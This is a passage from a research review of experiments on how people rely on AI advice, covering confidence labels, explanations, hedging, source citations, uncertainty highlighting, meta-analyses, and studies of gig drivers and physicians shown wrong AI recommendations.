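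A more recent experiment produced a large gain, but under unusual conditions. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The advice came with a label of high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles, the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven, it was either wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. The label was medium on the other five.

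Advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label matched, but by only 2 points when it did not. People often ignored correct answers that came with low confidence. Their self-anchoring score was 6.29 on the mismatched puzzles and 0.54 on the matched ones.

In the matched cases, which Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated", high confidence always meant the answer was right and low confidence always meant it was wrong. A calibrated model would still get some of its confident answers wrong, so the 20 points are closer to the most a confidence label could achieve than to what a real one would. Everyone saw both kinds of puzzle mixed together, so a high or low label was accurate only 8 times out of 15. People still seem to have followed the labels. This suggests that many users will act on a confidence label without knowing whether it is reliable, which makes its accuracy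 the developer's responsibility.

### Explanations that persuade

Many researchers expected explanations to help people spot an AI's mistakes, since a bad reason should be a warning sign. Zhang and colleagues also tested explanations, using a chart that showed how much each fact had moved the model's prediction towards a high or low income. They found no effect, but only nine people saw the chart.

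Larger experiments have often found that explanations make people accept more of an AI's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues point to Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time. Explanations raised people's accuracy because they made people more willing to accept all of the AI's answers, most of which were right. With a less accurate AI, the same explanations could have lowered people's accuracy. Schoeffer and colleagues point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that blindly accepting more advice can raise accuracy even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad.

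The kind of explanation may matter, but the evidence conflicts. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), explanations that listed the features behind a prediction made people rely on the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they did worse than they had without AI. Explanations that showed similar examples worked better, and people who saw them outperformed both the AI and people working alone. But in an experiment with 274 people, Casolin and colleagues found that neither kind improved reliance compared with advice alone. People who saw explanations that included examples relied more on wrong answers, although the examples seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. The results may differ because participants in the earlier study had to think aloud, which may have made them study the examples more carefully.

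Explanations can also make people surer of themselves without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered each question alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after they saw the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, yet their confidence rose over the three stages. They had read that the AI was about 76% accurate, so they would probably have done much better by copying its answers. Each extra point of confidence in their first answer cut the odds of their adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%.

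### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice largely because checking it is not worth the effort. In some earlier experiments, checking the explanation was about as hard as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal might see the AI's estimate for each ingredient, but judging those estimates is no easier than judging the meal. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking the answer much easier than working it out.

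In five studies, 731 people had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its route, which passed through a wall when its answer was wrong. On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. In a maze that size, checking whether a highlighted route crosses a wall is much quicker than finding the way out.

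Other variations of the experiment fit the same account. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right"), people relied on its wrong answers about as much as they did with no explanation. When the line changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Raising the reward for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

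Yin and colleagues had found no effect of a bonus, but their participants had to predict whether a stranger wanted a second date, which no amount of effort could reveal. In a maze, someone who tries harder can find out for certain whether the AI is wrong, so a bonus can encourage checking.

A route through a maze is also an unusually good explanation, because anyone can prove the answer right by following the route to the exit without crossing a wall. A list of the words that led a classifier to flag a hotel review gives no such proof that the review is fake. The result probably applies best to cases where an AI can point to something a person can quickly verify, such as the contract clause that supports its answer. The simulated AI's mistakes were also always visible in its explanation, whereas a real system may give a convincing reason for a wrong answer.

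### Making people think first

Another approach is to make it harder to accept advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right about the ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. They analysed results from 199 people.

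Some people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and one version of this display added a confidence figure whenever the AI was uncertain. Others had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image. These three obstacles gave similar results, so the table combines them under "forced reflection".

| Finding the ingredient highest in carbohydrates | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forced reflection |
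|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong answer | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but did not significantly improve their overall results. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the figures imply that people's accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to about 67%, as they became more sceptical of good advice too. This may be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a drug dose. Even with forced reflection, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI at all. Adding a confidence figure to the explanation made no significant difference.

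People also rated the system as more complex when it forced them to reflect (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64 when advice appeared at once). They reported slightly less trust in it and less desire to use it often, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. The people who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose its design by user ratings could end up with the one that leads people to accept the most mistakes.

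Showing people an AI's weaknesses can also backfire. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) gave 234 people a debugging exercise meant to teach them when to rely on an AI, but it made them rely on the AI less, possibly because they saw its failures so early. Like the obstacles in the meal experiment, the exercise changed how much people relied on the AI more than how well they judged when to rely on it.

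### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' *g*, which includes a small correction for sample size). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

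| People with AI compared with the better of the two | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

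The gain on creative tasks could be chance, since it rests on only 34 results, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in the routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between the two answers.

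The benefit of combining people with AI depended most on which of them was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. When judging hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, so they would have done better to leave the task to the AI. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If so, human help would be most effective where the AI is weakest.

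Showing confidence scores or explanations made no significant difference on average, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should give them less attention. That goes a little too far, because the results varied greatly between experiments, and an average can hide an explanation that works on large mazes among several that do nothing. The average is still strong evidence against assuming that adding a confidence score or an explanation to any decision aid will improve decisions.

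Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few researchers had tested the AI by itself.

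Vaccaro and colleagues report that explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but not over the better of the person alone and the AI alone. This would be expected if explanations mainly persuaded people to accept more advice from an AI that was better than they were, as in Lai and Tan's experiment. Giving the person and the AI different parts of the work was associated with better results on both comparisons. These are correlations across very different studies, so they do not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

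### Expert teams with several AIs

In *AI, Take the Wheel* (May 2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues studied two trivia tournaments with 23 players and 16 AI agents, which different developers had built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The conditions suited cooperation unusually well. The players were experienced, and the question writers had deliberately mixed things that are hard for people with things that are hard for AI. On the questions where people and AI worked together, a team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

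The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and an AI picked at random was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for someone who always knew which of the two AIs to pick. Sometimes the teams reached a right answer that neither they nor the AIs had given at first. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' workers, the teams had knowledge that covered some of the AIs' gaps.

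The confidence scores did little to help the teams. Video recordings suggest that teams based only 2.2% of their decisions on them, and those decisions were right 52.3% of the time. One problem was that scores from different systems were not comparable. On a question about the periodic table, one AI answered "carbon" with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered "nitrogen" with 87%. A score might have been useful when compared with others from the same AI, but not for choosing between the two AIs.

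Teams paid much more attention to whether the AIs agreed. This usually helped, but agreement could also mislead them. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

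Explanations had mixed value. Those that cited specific clues from the question were associated with a 12% increase in teams abandoning wrong answers. But teams were also drawn to explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer. Gor and colleagues did not vary the explanations at random, so better explanations may have accompanied easier questions. Teams improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament.

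### What these experiments leave out

That improvement is a reason to be cautious about the other experiments, most of which lasted less than an hour. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to calibrate trust and found no field studies among them. Nearly all the online studies used paid crowdworkers, and only eight of the laboratory studies recruited experts. The choice of participants seems to matter, because crowdworkers in the generative AI experiments tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did.

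The stakes were also low. A doctor has more reason to check an answer than a worker who loses 2 cents for a mistake, but may have less time. The low stakes could therefore bias the findings in either direction, and Yin and colleagues warned that their result on bonuses might not hold for life-or-death decisions.

Experimenters also make the AI fail far more often than a good product would, because they need mistakes to study. If an AI is wrong once in 100 cases, a participant who judges 40 cases has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no mistakes. The simulated AIs were wrong on 20% of the mazes, 25% of the meals and 50% of the logic puzzles. Zhang and colleagues used a real model but chose extra cases that were difficult for it, which lowered its accuracy from 84% to 75%. Participants who have seen several failures are probably more alert than someone whose AI has worked well for months,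 so the experiments may underestimate overreliance on very reliable systems.

Most of these AIs were also simple by current standards, or were just scripts. They gave a single answer from a short list, with a label or number beside it. A chatbot puts its answer, its explanation and any statement of uncertainty in the same fluent text, and the user can ask follow-up questions.

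## Experiments with chatbots that say how sure they are

A chatbot can hedge its answer in words, as in "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Its makers can also add a confidence label, colour the doubtful phrases, link to sources or offer a button for checking the answer. In experiments, most of these signals change what people think of an answer, but it is less clear whether they help people make better use of the chatbot.

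### Hedging in words

In an early test reported in *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that few members of the public could answer from memory. Participants could use any source they liked, and three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. Of these three groups, one saw no hedges. For the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

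People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, which was not significantly different from the result with no hedges. People without the AI did best, at 74.2%, and finished faster. That reflects the poor quality of this AI's answers more than any effect of hedging.

A further analysis separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong:

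| People's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Both kinds of hedge helped people reject wrong answers but also made them reject some right ones. The first-person hedges also seem to have made people warier of answers that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in the other two groups with AI. These are exploratory estimates, so the gap may be partly due to chance.

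The way people interpreted the hedges offers a possible explanation. Among those who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% attributed them to the AI's limits, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. People have a reason to doubt everything the AI produces if they think it is weak, but only the one answer if they think the question is hard.

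If so, the first-person hedge worked better overall partly because it lowered reliance on the AI in general, which helps when the AI is wrong half the time. The impersonal hedge did more to make people treat hedged and unhedged answers differently. It cut agreement with the AI from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge cut it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Because the hedges were placed at random, they gave no clue about which answers were wrong. If the AI had hedged all its wrong answers and none of its right ones, and people had reacted to each hedge as they did here, they would have been right about 72% of the time with first-person hedges and 71% with impersonal ones, up from 69% and 65%. These estimates average the figures in the table. By the same calculation, people without the AI would have been right 71% of the time. Perfectly placed hedges would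 therefore have brought people back to about the accuracy they had without the AI, but hardly above it, unless they had learned to take the hedges more seriously.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. People who saw them rated their willingness at 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no hedges and 3.36 for those who saw impersonal ones. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to avoid the wording that improved their accuracy the most. Kim and colleagues also warn that the first person could make unjustified confidence more persuasive.

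### Length and tone

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which leaves people to judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people do this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own. They measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities, which participants never saw. The 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old.

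On multiple-choice questions, people who saw ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models' token probabilities were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

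Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", at three different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The shortest version, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in an answer when the wording was surer, but also when the explanation was longer, even though the long explanations made them no better at spotting wrong answers.

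The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's real confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In these cases people's confidence was closer to the model's accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most participants had no special knowledge of the subjects, and they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions. Like the workers in Zhang and colleagues' census task, they had no better answer of their own when the model's was doubtful.

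A chatbot's tone can also lead people to trust it too much. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. (Sundar also co-wrote the MATCH model, with a different Liao.) The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and the assistant answered with false information, in styles that varied in how conversational they were. One answer was that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational.

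Liao and Sundar think that conversation weakens people's usual belief that machines lack human intuition. A chatbot's reply also seems tailored to the person's question. Neither a friendly manner nor a longer explanation shows whether the answer is right, so a company that adds hedges to a long, chatty answer may both raise and lower people's trust.

### Sources and buttons for checking

Links to sources let people check an answer, but many don't. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people without the AI reported searching the internet for 92.9% of the questions, compared with 19.1% for people whose AI expressed no uncertainty. Participants said they had based 64% to 72% of their answers on reading the sources the AI linked to, but they clicked a link on only 31% to 35% of the questions. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant wrote that when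 a link's title agreed with the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer".

Sunnie Kim, who led that study, looked more closely at sources with other colleagues in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They first asked people to think aloud while using a chatbot, which helped to identify the features of its answers that affected reliance, and then varied these features in a controlled experiment. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), providing sources made people more confident in their own answers and seemed to make the chatbot more credible. People who checked the sources became better at judging when they could rely on the chatbot, although they still followed some wrong answers.

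Sources can therefore help people who read them find mistakes, but they may also increase trust among people who only see that they exist. That added trust is a problem because chatbots can misrepresent their sources or invent them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* recommends providing accurate, relevant sources and highlighting inconsistencies in an answer. If a chatbot's explanation contradicts itself, the user can see that something is wrong without leaving the page or knowing the subject. But highlighting inconsistencies catches only some mistakes, because an answer can be consistent and still be false.

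Liao and Sundar's experiment included a tool that told people whether evidence supported the assistant's answer. Some people had to press a button to check the answer before continuing. Others could choose whether to press it, and nearly half did. A third group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and the rest had no way to check. Trust in the assistant fell only among people who pressed the button, so the warning icon alone did not lower it.

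People who choose to check may already be more doubtful than those who don't, so the group required to check is a fairer test of the tool. Because all the answers were wrong, any increase in doubt was an improvement. With a mostly accurate chatbot, a good checking tool should often make people trust an answer more.

### Colours, highlights and disclaimers

Marking parts of an answer can show people where to look. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025), people preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by how factual it was likely to be, and they found it easier to check than plain text. These are opinions about the design, so they don't show that people caught more mistakes.

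In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Bo, Wan and Anderson tested whether changing how a language model's advice was presented improved people's reliance on it. They gave 400 people logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate numbers from images. Participants answered alone, then saw the model's advice and answered again. The advice came with a disclaimer about relying on it, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer left implicit so that people had to work it out.

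All three changes were meant to improve reliance, but while they reduced overreliance, they generally did not make reliance more appropriate. Highlighting the uncertain parts, for instance, also made people more likely to reject correct advice. In some cases people became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model. Forced reflection had a similar effect in the meal experiment.

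The amount of text each uncertainty estimate covers also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for each token, for each relation (roughly, each claim that connects two things) and for the whole answer.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreement with the AI | Confidence in own final answer | Checking elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each token | rose | no reduction | – |
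| Each relation | did not rise | fell | fell |
| The whole answer | – | fell | – |

Showing uncertainty for each token made people agree with the AI more, whereas a warning should make them agree less when the answer is wrong. One possible reason is that marking a few words makes the rest of the answer look reliable. The marks can also reflect uncertainty about the wording rather than the fact.

The result for relations is more troubling, because this display looks the most helpful. People who saw it clicked fewer links, did fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. They seem to have used the display instead of checking elsewhere. That saves time if the display is accurate, but it also makes people less likely to notice when it is not.

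Highlighting made people more sceptical in Bo and colleagues' experiment, but in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, where it marked each token, people became more willing to agree. The two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of marks, so it is hard to tell which difference was responsible for the opposite results. A developer cannot safely assume that highlighting doubtful text will make people more careful.

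### Confidence labels on 5,151 screens

Warren and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, ran the largest of these experiments. They began by interviewing eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showing them mock-ups of confidence marks. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they interpreted confidence differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview. One participant took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

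They also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. When asking about health, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. About 95% checked a chatbot's answers sometimes but not always. To check, they mostly searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources, and seldom asked it how confident it was.

The experiment had 5,151 participants, who each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot conversation for at least 30 seconds. The question in the conversation was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong answer about the block multiplied force by mass instead of dividing, and the wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg.

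Some screenshots showed no confidence level or sources. Others showed a label reading high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), a chat bubble with the same information as the label, or icons for sources. A final version combined the icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach" or a suggestion to double-check.

Among people who saw a confidence label, those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62. Right answers also got 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label made as much difference as whether the answer was true. The two effects seemed to add together, which would make a wrong answer labelled "high confidence" look about as accurate as a right answer labelled "low confidence". Both effects were small, and it made little difference whether the label was a word, a number or a bubble.

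Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again. Ratings no longer differed by type of mark, while trust in right and wrong answers now differed by almost two standard deviations. Warren and colleagues conclude that accuracy matters most to people. That seems right, but the second ratings are little evidence of whether the marks are useful, because someone who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an estimate of how likely it was to be right. Chatbot users normally have to decide whether to trust an answer without being told if it is right, so the first ratings are a better guide to what the marks would do in a product.

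Trust also fell further after the reveal among people who had seen a high-confidence mark, by an average of 0.57 points compared with 0.41. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident mistakes damage trust more, so chatbots should lean towards expressing low confidence. Part of the difference is because high-confidence marks had raised people's initial trust, leaving it further to fall. People might also learn to ignore low-confidence marks, as they do some other alarms, if a chatbot routinely understated its confidence.

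People trusted the medical answers least, whatever confidence mark they carried. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the higher stakes. But the medical answers were also the only ones that always told people to consult a professional, which may have made them seem less certain. Warren and colleagues also suggest that confidence marks worked less well on medical questions, although in their statistical tests the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between topics.

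### Fewer people say "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how access to AI affects whether people decline to answer when they are unsure. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always leave a question blank or write that they didn't know.

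Marcoccia and colleagues chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. If the model had usually been right, people who stopped saying "I don't know" might have been sensibly following good advice. The experiments therefore show how access to AI changes the point at which people are willing to answer, not whether using AI makes people better or worse informed overall. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly.

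In the first four experiments, people with AI could choose whether to ask for its answer. In the fifth, the answer appeared automatically. In the last three experiments, some people also gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (live AI) | 36% | 6% | – | – |
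| Second (recorded AI answers) | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third, no money | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth, no money | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, money | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI almost stopped declining to answer. They gave more answers but got fewer right, so the AI's answers must have replaced some that people would otherwise have got right. The third experiment also asked about confidence. On average, people without AI or money rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100, compared with 75.9 for people with AI.

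Money made people ask for the AI's answer less often, and those with AI gave more right answers. But they still declined far less often than people without it. In the fourth experiment, a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question. The figures imply that over the six questions, people without AI lost about 3 cents on average and those with AI about 36 cents, so both groups would have done better by declining every time.

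Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings are also consistent with another explanation: people may have kept the same threshold and wrongly believed that the AI's answer met it. Under this payment rule, it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so someone who thinks their chance is 76% should answer.

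The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people have become careless about answering, higher stakes might help. If they overestimate the AI, they need better information about when it is likely to be wrong, which a hedge could provide. None of the five experiments tested whether a hedge would lead people to say "I don't know" again.

### Why the results differ

In the experiments by Kim, Steyvers and Warren and their colleagues, stated confidence moved people's judgments in the expected direction, but by different amounts. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a first-person hedge lowered confidence in the AI's answer by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, and an impersonal hedge lowered it by 0.30. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, ratings differed by only 0.15 points on a similar scale between high and low stated confidence. Wording may explain some of this gap, because a hedge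 at the start of a sentence is harder to overlook than a label below it. The design probably matters too, because Kim and colleagues' participants could compare answers with and without hedges, while Warren and colleagues' participants saw a single answer.

Hedges improved people's answers in one experiment but not in another, and the difference in tasks is a likely reason. Kim and colleagues' participants could look things up, and those who saw first-person hedges searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Steyvers and colleagues asked people to use only their own knowledge and the model's response, so people who doubted the model could do little more than guess. Both experiments required people to give an answer, so neither could show whether hedges make people more willing to say they don't know.

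Studies that ask people how much they trust a chatbot may also miss what they do with it. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but turned to AI more often, because it was available at any hour and they were afraid of looking incompetent in front of a person. One called it "terrible at math" but used it when stuck at two in the morning. A hedge would not tell these students anything new, since they already doubted the AI and used it for lack of someone else they felt able to ask. Eight interviews cannot show how common this is.

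The AI's accuracy affects the results most directly. The AI was wrong on half the questions in Kim and colleagues' experiment and in half of Warren and colleagues' screenshots, while Liao and Sundar's assistant always gave false information. When an AI is wrong this often, almost anything that makes people more sceptical looks useful. In Kim and colleagues' figures, an impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 points when the AI was right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right nine times in ten, adding that hedge to every answer would lower their accuracy by about 9 points, and adding a first-person hedge would lower it by about 2 points. On these figures, an impersonal hedge helps only when the answer's chance of being right is below about 57%, and a first-person hedge only when it is below about 74%.

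## Evidence from working use, reported failures and surveys

Most of the experiments lasted minutes, and the researchers usually made the AI fail often. People at work may use one system for months without noticing a failure, and may have their own money or patients at stake. Evidence about them comes from studies of working use, reports of failures and surveys. This evidence is closer to ordinary life than the experiments are, but cause and effect are usually harder to establish from it.

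### Gig drivers with an earnings forecast

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 gig drivers in four American cities a tool that recommended which hours to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers, who worked for companies such as Uber and DoorDash, could use it for seven days and answered a short survey after each day. Some saw a single estimate for the week, and some saw an estimate for each day. Others saw a range, from what they might earn in a bad week to a good one. The rest saw the same range with more cautious wording, which gave the average earnings of "a driver following this schedule" instead of what "you will earn".

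Before anyone had used the tool, drivers who saw the plain range trusted it more than those who saw a single figure (4.18 against 3.34 on a five-point scale). The cautious wording removed the gain (3.37). Showing uncertainty can therefore raise trust, but perhaps not for the best reason, since three of the four interviewed drivers who had seen ranges said they focused to some extent on the optimistic figure.

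Drivers' trust in the tool rose over the week and came to depend less on whether the estimates seemed accurate. On the first day, drivers who found the estimate accurate trusted the tool more than those who did not. In Chen and colleagues' statistical model, this gap closed by about the fourth day.

Reliance appeared to fall over the same period, but the measure is hard to interpret. Each evening, drivers reported whether they meant to rely on the tool more, about the same or less the next day, scored as 1, 0 or −1. Anyone who skipped the next day's activities also scored −1. The average was 0.04, so most drivers meant to rely on the tool about as much as before. The score could fall because fewer drivers planned to increase their use and more were leaving the study, even if those who stayed used the tool just as much.

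Eleven of the 12 drivers shown the cautiously worded range lasted the full week, compared with only 6 of the 13 shown a single estimate. If drivers who disliked the tool were more likely to drop out, those who remained would make it look better than it was. The team also reached different results about the cautious wording in two published analyses of the same drivers. In one, the wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool than a single estimate did, and in the other it made no reliable difference. The trust scores from before the drivers used the tool are the safest result, because nobody yet had a reason to drop out.

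### Doctors given wrong advice

Training doctors in AI does not reliably protect them from AI's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

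Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If that difference came entirely from the three cases with errors, the wrong advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice may have been larger.

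The patients were fictitious, and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Every physician had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none.

A follow-up trial gives some of the best evidence that showing uncertainty helps professionals. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained planted errors in three cases. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

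The ratings came from averaging the judgments of three language models from different families. This probably worked unusually well because the researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When an error is not planted, other models may make it too, and the traffic light could stay green. The physicians also saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

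Citations had a more mixed effect in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). The accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with help from a language model. The physicians also judged whether each answer's cited sources supported it.

| | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
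| No supporting citation | 34% | 92% |
| Supporting citation | 77% | 35% |

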